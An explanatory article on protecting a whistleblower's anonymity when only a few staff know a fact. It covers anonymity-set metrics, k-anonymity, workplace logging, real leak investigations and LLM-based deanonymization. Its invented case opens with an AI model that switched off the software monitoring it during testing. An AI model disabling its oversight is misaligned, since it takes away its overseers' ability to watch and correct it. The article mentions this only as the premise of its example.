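# Protecting a reporter's anonymity when only a few staff know a safety-relevant fact

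## What is the difference between anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reporting?

Anonymous reporting means warning someone about a danger or wrongdoing without giving one's name. Employers run hotlines for it, regulators run web portals, and news organisations publish instructions for people who want to send them documents. In ordinary speech, "anonymous" also covers confidential reporting, in which the reporter gives a name to someone who promises to keep it secret, and pseudonymous reporting, in which the reporter writes under a code name. The three differ in who could later identify the reporter, which matters most when only a few colleagues share the information.

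In an invented case, an AI developer is about to release a new model, and six people have clearance for the project that tests it for dangerous behaviour. In one test, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it. One of the six, an engineer who helps run the tests, reads the final draft of the public safety report and finds that it doesn't mention that result. She asks the project lead about it at the weekly meeting, and he says the run was faulty. That evening she reopens the results file, sees nothing wrong with the run, and decides that someone outside the project should know.

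SiliconANGLE (2025) described a system at OpenAI called "tenting", which restricts information about a project, including code, data and even conversations, to the staff working on it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only colleagues with access could discuss it with the people working on it. A compartmentalised project, which only named, cleared staff may see or discuss, protects trade secrets but also gives the employer a list of everyone who could have known.

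The engineer is the reporter, the person who reports a concern, and whoever receives her report is the recipient. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body such as the sector's regulator, and the public, which includes the press and any other outsider. She could report to any of them, and with each she would have to decide how much to reveal about herself.

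### The three kinds of report

In a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name and promises to keep it from others. The usual condition, according to Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, is that the name stays secret unless the reporter consents. CIRAS, a British safety-reporting service, has worked this way since 1996 and does not take anonymous reports. Its analysts talk to the reporter at length, remove details that could identify anyone, pass the concern to the company and bring back the answer, as CIRAS's *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains. The reporter can then ask the company further questions through the analysts. CIRAS destroys any identifying details it holds when the case closes.

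The weakness of confidential reporting is that somebody knows the reporter's name and could be forced to reveal it. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) models a leak to the press as a game between the reporter, a journalist, the boss and the allies on either side. If the boss's side can coerce a journalist who knows the name, the reporter may lose both her anonymity and her story. Courts can apply such pressure too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the case of Thomas Tamm, who told the New York Times journalists keeping his name secret that they did not have to go to jail for him.

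The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. If the engineer posts an unsigned letter to the regulator, nobody there can reveal her name, even if a court or a minister demands it. They could still hand over the letter or, if the report was electronic, its metadata (information about a file or message, such as its author's account, its time of creation or the network address it came from). According to GlobaLeaks' *Threat model*, the security guide to a free reporting platform, the software leaves the metadata in submitted files by default because it is part of the original evidence. The regulator also cannot reply to an unsigned letter, so it cannot ask which run the engineer means or tell her what came of her warning.

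In pseudonymous reporting, the reporter writes under a lasting code or account, to which the recipient can reply. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define a pseudonym as an identifier other than a person's real name, and introduce it because complete anonymity "would prevent any useful two-way communication". Only the reporter needs to know the real name. But the recipient could be made to hand over the whole correspondence, and the code ties every message in it to one person. An answer about working hours in March and another about a software tool in May may each fit several of the six but together fit only the reporter. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an observer forgets nothing, so the group of possible senders can shrink as messages accumulate but cannot grow again.

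Official labels do not always match these definitions. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to AI providers, takes reports that the Commission calls anonymous. But officials can question the reporter through a secure inbox, and the reporter can reply, which makes the exchange pseudonymous. Reporters may also give their names, since the tool accepts reports "confidentially and, if desired, anonymously" (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff receive all reports, so they would know a named reporter's identity, but they need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI and had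 a small part in drafting the channel's policies, adds that it cannot verify these protections in practice. The AI Office also runs the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details, so an engineer who used that form by mistake would lose her anonymity.

"Confidential" also has more than one meaning. GlobaLeaks applies it to anyone who connects through an ordinary browser, even if they haven't told the recipient who they are, because third parties could log their network address. CIRAS uses it to mean a promise to protect the reporter's name. A reporter therefore needs to find out what a channel records and who reads it. If she is unsure, she can report without a name and add it later, but she can't withdraw a name once she has given it.

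### Three things to hide

An investigator might want to discover more than the reporter's name. Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish anonymity from undetectability and unlinkability. Something is undetectable if an observer cannot tell whether it exists, and two things are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell whether they are related. The engineer therefore has three separate secrets: her name, the fact that anyone reported at all, and the link between her contact with an outsider and what the outsider now knows.

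It helps to hide that a report was made at all, because an employer who suspects nothing has no reason to start looking. But a reporter can easily give this away. The threat model of Hush Line, a service for receiving tips, lists workplace networks among the observers that passively log who connects to what. Tools that scramble the message can make this worse. The Tor browser relays traffic through several computers to hide which site a person visits, but anyone monitoring the network can see that the person is using Tor. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues warn that this can sharply narrow the field of suspects. They make the same point about the messaging app Signal, using an example very close to the engineer's. If six people have access to a document and five of them never use Signal, the sixth might be unwise to send it that way.

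A subtler protection is to hide the link between the reporter and the report. Suppose the engineer sits on a standards committee and talks to the regulator's staff every month. Her employer knows about the calls and later learns that the regulator has heard of the missing test, but it cannot show that the calls were the source. Some communication networks, such as mix networks, provide similar protection by shuffling messages in transit. An observer may see who sends and receives messages, and when, but be unable to match senders to recipients.

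These distinctions don't account for what the content of a report reveals about its sender. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume in most of their definitions that an observer learns nothing about the sender from the message itself, though they concede in a footnote that style, favourite phrases and repeated grammatical errors can link one message to another. The assumption fails at a more basic level for the engineer, because her message contains a fact that only six people knew.

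A channel can therefore keep the engineer's name secret but leave other clues to her identity exposed. Suppose she uses a regulator's portal from home, over an encrypted connection, and signs with a code. The regulator then writes to the company and asks why the safety report omits the monitoring test. From the letter, the company learns that somebody has reported and which project the report concerns. It checks its access log, which records when each account opened, copied or printed a file, and finds that the engineer opened the results on the evening after the meeting. The company learns this without anyone breaking the encryption or bribing an official. GlobaLeaks acknowledges that its platform cannot protect people whose own submission identifies them as the only owner of the data or a recent viewer of it.

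### Anonymous to whom?

Whether a person is anonymous depends on who is trying to identify them. Pfitzmann and Hansen define a person as anonymous from an observer's perspective if that observer cannot "sufficiently identify" the person within a set of candidates, called the anonymity set. The word "sufficiently" matters in a workplace because a manager who is fairly sure who made a report can leave that person off the next project without the proof a court may want.

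At least five observers surround the engineer, and they know different things.

- **Her manager**, the project lead, remembers who asked about the missing result and needs no log to form a suspicion.
- **The security team** has the logs and may never hear about the meeting. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried the company's statement that its own investigation had confirmed the breach. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation, according to the Wall Street Journal as cited in The News International's *OpenAI takes action against three researchers over sensitive information* (2026).
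- **Colleagues** know how she writes and what worries her, and she may have confided in one of them. They can also do harm themselves: Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that junior staff sometimes turn on a reporter when they believe that management tacitly approves.
- **The regulator** may be the one observer she is willing to tell, provided that the name goes no further.
- **The public** includes every future employer. British construction firms, over 40 of them, each paid £3,000 a year for a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 people, among them workers who had raised health and safety concerns.

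The same report can therefore count as a different type for different people. If the engineer reports through a lawyer who withholds her name, the report is confidential for the lawyer and anonymous for the regulator. Press sources are often in a similar position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, and a journalist can know who such people are while readers and the sources' employers do not.

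### What reporters gain and recipients lose

Reporters want anonymity mainly because they fear retaliation, and with reason. Beri and Baker sampled 30 well-known cases dating from 1978 to 2020 and found that between 57 and 67 percent of the reporters suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing information. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and roughly half of the reporters saw their careers suffer. Only four had sought anonymity. All four had it for a time, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. These last figures are a poor guide to the odds for other reporters, because Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of famous whistleblowers, and a reporter who is never identified is less likely to become famous. *Call on AI Companies* also describes interviews with current and former staff at AI developers, many of whom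 did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system.

*Anonymity and unnamed concerns*, guidance from Scotland's whistleblowing ombudsman (INWO), warns that gaps in the information in an anonymous report may prevent an effective investigation. It recommends that organisations follow the official standards for such concerns but does not oblige them to. GlobaLeaks similarly says that recipients must follow up a formal report with a name but may choose whether to follow up an anonymous tip. Anonymity can also weaken the reporter's legal position. Transparency International notes that some organisations offer anonymous reporters less protection because no document ties the worker to the disclosure. An engineer who loses her job after sending an unsigned letter, for example, first has to show that she wrote it. Transparency International believes that people who report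 anonymously and are later identified against their will should have full protection.

An anonymous report is also harder to believe. A regulator who receives an unsigned note about a missing test cannot tell whether it comes from one of the six or from a competitor repeating gossip. The engineer could settle the doubt by giving the run number, the date and the wording of the deleted paragraph. Each detail would make the note more credible, but it would also make the engineer easier to find if the regulator repeated it to the company.

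## Why does removing the name fail when few people know the fact?

If the engineer's employer learns that somebody has told a regulator about the missing monitoring test, it can start looking for her without knowing her name, because its clearance records already list the six people who knew about the test. Those six are the engineer's anonymity set, meaning all the people who could have sent the report, given what the investigator knows.

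A more secure channel, such as an encrypted portal, cannot add anyone to the set of five people the engineer can hide among. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that no security mechanism can take knowledge away from an observer who already has it. They measure a system's effect by comparing a person's anonymity before and after the observer has watched the system at work, and they warn that a perfect result may mean very little. If someone had no anonymity at the start, a system that preserves it completely still leaves her with none.

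### From six suspects to fewer than three

The number of people in an anonymity set is a poor guide to how well it protects them, because some may be much likelier suspects than others. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, illustrate this with a relay server called a pool mix. In each round, the server shuffles a batch of new messages with a few left over from earlier rounds, forwards most of them and keeps the rest. Any message could in principle have stayed since the first round, so the anonymity set includes everyone who has ever used the server and grows without limit. But a message from long ago has almost certainly left already. Serjantov and Danezis calculate that a server with 100 new messages a round and a pool of 10 protects a sender about as well as one that shuffles 140 messages and keeps none. Similarly, the claim that "anyone in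 the company could have heard about it" can add people to a list of suspects who are unlikely to be the reporter.

Serjantov and Danezis therefore replace the count with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The investigator gives each suspect a probability p of being the sender, and the entropy H is the sum, over all suspects, of p × log₂(1/p). H is measured in bits and is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the investigator would need to ask to identify the sender. Serjantov and Danezis call H the "effective size". Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, object that a size should range from one person to the whole group, which a figure in bits does not. They instead use 2 to the power H, the effective set size, which is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the investigator equally uncertain.

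If the investigator has no reason to suspect any of the six more than the others, each has a probability of 1/6. H is then log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and the effective set size is 6.

Now suppose the investigator asks around and learns that the engineer raised the missing result at the weekly meeting, and that an analyst on the project had raised it a few weeks earlier. The investigator thinks someone who has already complained is five times as likely to be the reporter as someone who hasn't. The engineer had also opened the results file shortly before the report, and the investigator thinks this makes her another four times as likely. These weights are invented, but investigators make judgements of this kind even if they never write down a number.

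| Suspect | Evidence | Weight | Share of suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Raised the issue, opened the file | 5 × 4 = 20 | 20/29, or 69% |
| The analyst | Raised the issue | 5 | 5/29, or 17% |
| Each of the other four | None | 1 | 1/29, or 3% |

With these shares, H falls to 1.48 bits and the effective set size to about 2.8, even though all six people are still in the anonymity set. Andersson and Lundin doubt that entropy is the right measure for someone who tries one suspect after another, as an employer might in a series of interviews. But that method gets easier too. If each interview settled whether the person was the reporter, an employer with no evidence would need 3.5 interviews on average, and one that started with the most likely suspect would need 1.7.

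*Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) independently developed a similar measure. It divides H by its maximum for a group of that size, so 1 means equal suspicion and 0 means certainty. The engineer's group scores 0.57. Díaz and colleagues suggest roughly 0.8 as an adequate level, but they think the measure needs intensive testing before anyone fixes a minimum. A drawback for small teams is that a group of two equally likely suspects gets a perfect 1.

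Multiplying 5 by 4 treats the complaint and the visit to the file as independent clues, an assumption that an angry manager may not notice. But a person who doubts a result will naturally look at it again, whether or not she then writes to a regulator. If the visit deserves a weight of only 2, the engineer's share drops to 10/19, or 53 percent. Even at 69 percent, an employer that acted on its suspicion would punish the wrong person in nearly one case in three.

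The effective set size can also hide how exposed one person is. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that a system can offer strong anonymity overall "without doing anything for the 'likely suspects'". Suppose the engineer's share stays at 69 percent, but the remaining 31 percent is spread evenly over a thousand employees instead of five. The effective set size rises from 2.8 to about 16, but she is in as much danger as before. A reporter should therefore look at her own share of the suspicion as well as the size of the group.

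### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Organisations that release medical records face a similar problem. In the 1990s the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, without names, and also sold the records to industry. Sweeney (2002) describes in *k-Anonymity* how she bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and matched it with the medical records. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only he lived in his postal district, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records. She had estimated earlier that postal district, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87 percent of the US population.

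Her remedy was to make the records less specific until nobody could be singled out. A table has k-anonymity if every combination of traits that an outsider could look up elsewhere appears in at least k records. The publisher might replace a date of birth with a year, for example, or remove the last digit of a postal code. A regulator could adopt a similar rule for reports and withhold from a company any fact that fewer than, say, five of its employees could have known.

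In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues showed two ways such a rule can fail. In their invented hospital table, each patient shares an age band and a partial postal code with three others. A woman looks for her 31-year-old neighbour and finds four records that could be his. All four patients have cancer, so she knows his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate that if a table of 60,000 people had three possible diagnoses and groups of five, about 148 groups would each contain only one diagnosis, which would expose some 740 people.

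Staff surveys have the same weakness. Suppose an AI developer asks its safety staff whether they have seen managers withhold a test result, and publishes the answers only for teams of five or more. If all five members of a team answer yes, their manager knows what each of them said. Machanavajjhala and colleagues would require every group to contain a variety of answers. But under that rule, the developer would have to suppress a unanimous yes, the most alarming result it could get.

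The other failure comes from side information, which is what the observer knows from outside the table. In the same hospital, a second patient's record could be any of four, two showing heart disease and two a viral infection. An acquaintance who knows that people of the patient's nationality rarely have heart disease can infer a viral infection with near certainty. An employer has far more side information. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) assumes that the organisation under investigation has near-complete knowledge of its own internal affairs. This may overstate what a large company knows about its staff, but it is reasonable for a project lead with a team of six. A regulator that counts six people who could have written the engineer's letter cannot know that the project lead remembers her question at the meeting.

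### What the content gives away

Sweeney needed three ordinary facts to find the governor. A report about a safety problem usually contains more revealing facts, because the reporter wants the recipient to believe it. The table below lists five details the engineer might include in her letter.

| Detail in the letter | Whom it points to | What the regulator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures from the test | People who had seen the results file | A number to compare with the company's records |
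| The date on which the paragraph disappeared from the draft | People who had seen both versions | The right place to look in the document's history |
| The project lead's remark that the run was faulty | People in the room at the weekly meeting | Evidence that a manager knew |
| The team's own name for the monitoring software | People who work with it | Very little, since a plain description would do |
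| The complaint that the safety report omits the test | The engineer and the analyst, who had both made it before | The whole point of the letter |

Combining these clues narrows the list of possible reporters, much as combining Weld's birthday with his sex and address narrowed the list of possible matches. Four people may have seen the figures and four may have been at the meeting, but perhaps only two did both. The investigator can narrow the list this far using the words of the letter and a few memories, before anyone searches the logs or compares writing styles.

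The last row of the table is the hardest to avoid, because a conscientious employee often raises a problem internally before reporting it externally. The external report then repeats an argument managers have already heard from her.

Tyler Shultz was in this position at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology did not work as advertised. Shultz, a junior employee whose grandfather sat on the board, emailed the chief executive in 2014 about unreliable tests and the company's handling of its data. He resigned after the company's president dismissed the complaints, and later became a confidential source for John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal. In 2015, before Carreyrou's first article appeared, Theranos suspected Shultz, and its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house. It is unclear how much of the suspicion came from the match between his emails and Carreyrou's inquiries,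 and how much from other clues. But the emails gave the company a short list of suspects, and when a journalist puts allegations to a company before publication, the company can compare them with past complaints.

### Does leaving out the details help?

Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that all correct personal data help to identify someone, so a person who wants to stay anonymous without lying can only reveal less. Lying could confuse the investigator, but one planted error would let the company easily discredit the whole letter. The engineer could write only that the company's safety reports leave out bad results. If 300 employees work on testing, safety and product releases, any of them might have written that.

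The regulator can do little with such a letter because it does not identify the model, the test or the month. If the regulator asks the company a general question, the company can reply that its reports include every valid result. Sweeney noticed the same problem in databases, where suppressing enough information to protect people can leave the data "practically useless".

The vague letter may not protect the engineer for long either. If the regulator takes it seriously, it will investigate until it finds the monitoring test and then ask about it. The company will then look for someone who knew about the test, which cuts the number of suspects from 300 to six. Richter and Kusner point out that even if the organisation never sees the report, it sees the auditor arrive, and the audit itself can reveal who probably reported if only a few employees had access to the information.

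Some details are still worth removing because they would help the company identify the author much more than they would help the regulator investigate. A regulator that can demand documents does not need the run number if it knows the type of test and the rough period, since it can ask for all tests of that type. It does not need the team's jargon either, and it may be able to get the project lead's explanation from the project lead. Leaving these details out keeps the letter from singling out the engineer among the six. But she is still one of the six, and her question at the meeting still draws suspicion to her, because the letter's subject is enough to remind people of it.

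### What a second report adds

A vague letter also invites follow-up questions, and each answer gives the investigator another list of people to compare with the first. Suppose the engineer later reports a separate problem, a security lapse that seven people knew about. Only she and one of the four quiet colleagues appear on both lists. If the company believes the same person sent both reports, the analyst and the other three colleagues are no longer suspects. With the earlier weights, the engineer now has 20 of the 21 remaining points of suspicion, or 95 percent, and the effective set size is about 1.2.

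The method depends on the belief that there was only one reporter. If two people reported independently, the company may accuse somebody who is on both lists but reported nothing. A reporter who has to write twice would therefore want the two letters to have as little in common as possible, so that the company can't link them. That is difficult when both concern the same project and arrive at the same office.

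Better software does not remove the problem. In *Riposte*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and Mazières (2017) describe a messaging system that hides who wrote a message among everyone using it in the same period. They acknowledge that an observer who watches over many periods, as people come and go, can still work out statistically who is probably behind a series of messages. They treat defending against this attack as a separate problem. The attack usually gets harder as the group gets bigger, they add, but the engineer's group has only six people.

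The second piece of information does not have to come from the reporter. Sweeney shows that two versions of the same records can each satisfy k-anonymity and still expose people when combined. In her example, one table blurs race and postal code and the other blurs the year of birth. Both list each patient's medical complaint, so a reader can match the rows and recover combinations that belong to only one person. Similarly, a regulator's letter might identify the project but not the month, and a newspaper article might give the month but not the project. If both mention the monitoring test, the company can connect them and learn both the project and the month.

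Sweeney's solution is to base every later release on the first, so that nothing becomes more specific than it already was. A careful recipient could follow this rule when writing to the company. A reporter who followed it when answering the regulator could confirm what she had written but add almost nothing, which would defeat the purpose of most follow-up questions.

### How compartments shrink the set

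In an ordinary office, facts spread. Someone mentions a bad test result at lunch, a colleague from another team hears about it, and within a week nobody could list everyone who knows. This is inconvenient for the company but helps protect a reporter's anonymity. A compartmentalised project is designed to stop facts from spreading this way.

The best-known example at an AI developer is OpenAI's "tenting" system. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) linked the tighter rules to fears of corporate espionage. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI described them as part of a broader investment in security. Neither article suggests that the company meant to catch people who report safety concerns, or gives the number of people in a tent. But a clearance list can help identify those people as well as it can help identify spies.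 The fingerprint scans that SiliconANGLE mentions for sensitive labs can also do both if the company keeps a record of who went in.

One person told the Financial Times, on which both accounts draw, that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that more people later got access to only the things they needed. This change can make a reporter easier to identify if the report combines several facts, even though more people know each fact. Suppose that twelve people work on a project and all of them can see everything. A letter that compares the test results with the draft safety report could have come from any of the twelve. If the company instead gives eight of them access to the results and seven access to the draft, with only three able to see both, the same letter points to those three.

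The engineer is also no better hidden if the company clears twenty more people one month after her report. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that people who join later do not belong to the anonymity set, because the observer knows they were not there at the time. New colleagues can hide her only if they learn of the fact before she reports it.

Richter and Kusner think the problem is particularly acute in AI, because employees and contractors are likely to notice many of the risks of advanced systems before any outsider can. In their view, neither the timing of a safety audit nor what it examines should let a developer work out which employee reported. When only a few people have access to the information, the developer probably can work this out, because the people best placed to notice a danger are the ones on the access list.

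### Punishing everyone on the list

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues point out that an employer may not need to identify a reporter to retaliate against her. If she is anonymous among only ten people, her employer can easily punish all ten. They call this the "punish-them-all" attack, and no cryptography can stop it, because the employer already knows who is in the group. Their defence is to make the group very large. In one trial their system handled nearly 2.9 million messages in 32 hours, and they argue that punishing a million people would be too expensive in most situations. But the engineer is anonymous only among the six people who knew about the test, however many strangers were using the same system that day.

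Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues argue this but give no cases, and an employer might hesitate. The six may be the only people who understand the tests, and replacing them could delay the release the company was trying to protect. Five of them have also done nothing the company objects to, and they may become angry enough to report something themselves.

But the company could punish all six without dismissing them, by closing the project, moving them to dull work or leaving them out of the next tent. It could also punish only the likeliest suspects. With the weights used earlier, the engineer and the analyst together account for 25/29 of the suspicion. A manager who quietly dropped both would have about a six in seven chance of punishing the reporter, without finding out who wrote the letter. The analyst would lose a good project for having raised the same concern at work, which would teach the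 other four not to raise it.

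## How do employers trace a report to a person?

An employer trying to identify a reporter usually starts by establishing exactly what information got out. It then lists everyone who had access to that information, shortens the list using logs and dates, and checks whether anyone left on it has been in touch with outsiders.

In the engineer's case, the regulator asks the company why its safety report omits the monitoring test. The reporter must have complained after the paragraph disappeared from the draft and before the regulator wrote its letter, so the company knows roughly when the reporter acted. The clearance list has six names. The access log shows who opened the results between those dates, and the mail server shows whether anyone wrote to the regulator. Each step leaves fewer people, so the company can examine each one more closely. For example, it can easily read a year of email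 from two employees, which would be impractical for a thousand.

### What company systems record

An audit trail is a series of access-log entries that lets an investigator reconstruct what happened to a file. Other systems keep their own records, which an investigator can match by account and time.

| System | What it can record | What it could add to the search for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| File storage and document tools | Who opened, searched for, edited, copied or downloaded a file | She reopened the results on the evening after the meeting |
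| Print server | Account, document name, number of pages, time | Whether anyone took the draft away on paper |
| Email and chat | Sender, recipient, time and usually the full text | Her earlier questions, and samples of her writing |
| Network equipment | Which sites each device connected to, even if encryption hides the content | A visit to the regulator's portal from the office |
| Managed laptops and phones | Installed apps, files copied to USB drives, sometimes screenshots or keystrokes | A messaging app that none of the other five uses |
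| Door badges | Which card opened which door, and when | Who was in the building when someone printed the draft |

Which of these records an employer has depends on what it chooses to log and how long it keeps the logs. The engineer can avoid creating several kinds of record by using her own phone at home. Taking a work laptop home helps much less, because the employer's administration software runs on the laptop itself and can record what she types before a messaging app encrypts it.

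Some employers also use software that tracks each account's normal activity, such as how many files it opens in a day and at what hours, and raises an alert when the account departs from that pattern. This works best against bulk copying, such as when an employee who usually opens 20 files a day downloads 4,000 in one evening. The engineer opened one file that she already used in her work, so the software probably wouldn't have flagged her.

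Alerts matter more once the company has a short list. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of staff each month, and each flag is independent, there is about a 45 percent chance that it flags at least one of the engineer's five innocent colleagues over a year. A security team that watches thousands of people may dismiss such an alert as noise, but the same alert looks significant when the team is reviewing the past records of six suspects.

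### Reality Winner: six people printed the document

In 2017, US investigators got from a journalist's inquiry to a confession in four days. FBI agent Garrick (2017) describes how in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*. Reality Winner, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, printed a classified intelligence report on about 9 May and mailed it to a news outlet a few days later. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency that had written the report and gave the agency a copy. Garrick names neither organisation, but HuffPost identifies them as the National Security Agency (NSA) and The Intercept.

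The NSA compared the copy with its own files and confirmed which report had leaked. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. The agency then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had had email contact with the outlet. She had used a personal account, according to *Reality Winner*, Wikipedia's article on the case. When Garrick spoke to her at home on 3 June, she admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it.

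Winner sent the document by post, but the emails set her apart from the five other people who had printed it. The Intercept's effort to check that the report was genuine also helped the investigators, because the creases in the document led them to focus on printing. They did not need to break into the outlet's systems or make a journalist talk.

### LuxLeaks: a trace nineteen months old

The person who took a file may not be on the list of people with permission to read it. In May 2012 a French television programme, Cash Investigation, showed confidential tax rulings from the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg. In these rulings, the Luxembourg authorities approved in advance how multinational companies would be taxed. The Tribunal d'arrondissement de Luxembourg (2016), which later tried the case, described how PwC looked for the source.

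PwC found that Antoine Deltour, an auditor, had copied more than 45,000 pages on 13 October 2010, the day before he left the firm. According to the charges, he accessed the rulings between 18:48 and 19:17 that evening. The Accountant reports that he came across the rulings while copying training documents. Deltour had no right to read them. PwC's archivists scanned each ruling and moved it to a restricted folder, but files they dragged there, instead of copying and pasting, did not pick up the restrictions. A search limited to staff with permission to read the rulings would have missed him. PwC found him because its systems had also recorded what people did, and it could still consult those records after the broadcast, nineteen months later.

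In November 2014 ICIJ, an international consortium of journalists, published a much larger set of documents. Sixteen were dated after Deltour left PwC, so the firm knew he could not have taken those and began a second inquiry. It led to Raphaël Halet, whom ICIJ names as the other source. Halet's job was to collect, scan, file and send out clients' tax returns, so he had an ordinary reason to handle such papers. PwC's auditors noted that he had opened files on two clients twelve minutes apart on 16 November 2012. He passed documents to a journalist, Edouard Perrin, on the same day.

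To protect Halet, Perrin had suggested passing the documents through unsent email drafts. Halet created a new account, attached the documents to drafts, and gave Perrin the password so that he could collect them at agreed hours. PwC therefore had no message to intercept, but there was still a record of Halet opening the files at work. PwC then got a French court's permission to examine his home computers, and a bailiff and a computer expert copied his correspondence with Perrin from them.

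The judges who sent the LuxLeaks case to trial noted that PwC had identified Deltour and Halet from computer traces alone, without any search ordered by the investigating judge. An appeal court acquitted Deltour in 2018 (Tax Justice Network, 2018), and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled in Halet's favour.

### Marked copies

An employer can also prepare for a leak by making each copy of a document slightly different. Similarly, many colour laser printers automatically add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, which encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The copy of Winner's document that The Intercept published had these dots, and outside researchers decoded a printing date of 9 May 2017, which matches the affidavit. Garrick does not mention the dots, and the NSA's print records would have given it the same information, so the dots may have played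 no part in finding her.

Employers can also give each person a copy with slightly different wording. If a document has n places where the author can choose between two harmless variants, it can have 2^n versions. Three such places give eight versions, enough for everyone on the engineer's project, and eleven are enough for 2,000 employees. The variants can be very small. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but differed in whether one or two spaces followed each sentence.

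Hidden watermarks work on the same principle but alter the appearance of the page or screen. A program can shift lines of text by a fraction of a millimetre, or lay a faint pattern over a window so that even a photograph of the screen contains the viewer's account number. Little public evidence exists about how often AI developers use such marks.

Retyping a document removes the dots, the spacing and the watermark, but keeps any altered wording. Paraphrasing removes that too, unless the alteration is to a fact. If the engineer's company gave each of the six a draft with a slightly different test score, and the regulator repeated the score from her letter to the company, the company would know the letter came from her copy, however carefully she had paraphrased it. She could detect this by comparing her copy with a colleague's, but she would have to tell the colleague why she wanted to compare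 them. A mark identifies only the copy, so if she left her draft on a desk and someone else photographed it, the company would trace the photograph to her.

### Searching with a language model

The NSA and PwC had leaked documents to compare with their own files. A news article or a regulator's letter may contain only a few facts, and the employer then has to find every file and conversation that includes them. OpenAI has partly automated this work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can access internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The program suggests which files or channels contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

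The account comes from one unnamed insider. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of anonymous disclosures about AI companies, dates it to February 2026. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. It is also unclear how often the program identifies the wrong file, whether OpenAI uses it on regulators' letters as well as news articles, and whether it was used in the investigation of three researchers that CBS News reported in October 2026.

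The tool would have plenty of material. Of 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected from the year to February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety, and most of those 16 reached the public through the press. But a tool that searches everything could occasionally help a reporter. If it found that the analyst had once mentioned the monitoring test in a chat channel with 40 members, the company would have at least 40 people to consider instead of six, provided its investigators were willing to look beyond the most likely suspects.

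Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which it announced to employees in April 2026, collected more detailed data about staff for a different purpose. It recorded keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI models could learn how people use computers (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta said the data was "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

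Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta halted its mouse-tracking programme in June because people across the company could access sensitive recordings, including private conversations. An engineer had discovered the problem. The programme was still on hold in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed.

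Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta used the data to look for leakers. But a keystroke record made for training could include a message to a journalist typed on a work computer, even if the app then encrypted it. Pausing the recording might not help much, because an employee who paused it for half an hour just before a leak could look suspicious.

### Can the writing identify its author?

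The writing in a report can also help identify its author. Stylometry, the study of writing style, compares habits people rarely notice in themselves, such as how often they use small words like "of" and "but" and how they build sentences. Language models can also compare what people write about, and the largest recent experiments rely mainly on this comparison of content.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

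Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists had described their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the interviews, had published the transcripts with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who talked about past research, the agent identified nine correctly, as far as the researchers could verify, and two wrongly. A reporter faces a similar risk, because descriptions of particular projects can identify people even if they don't give their names.

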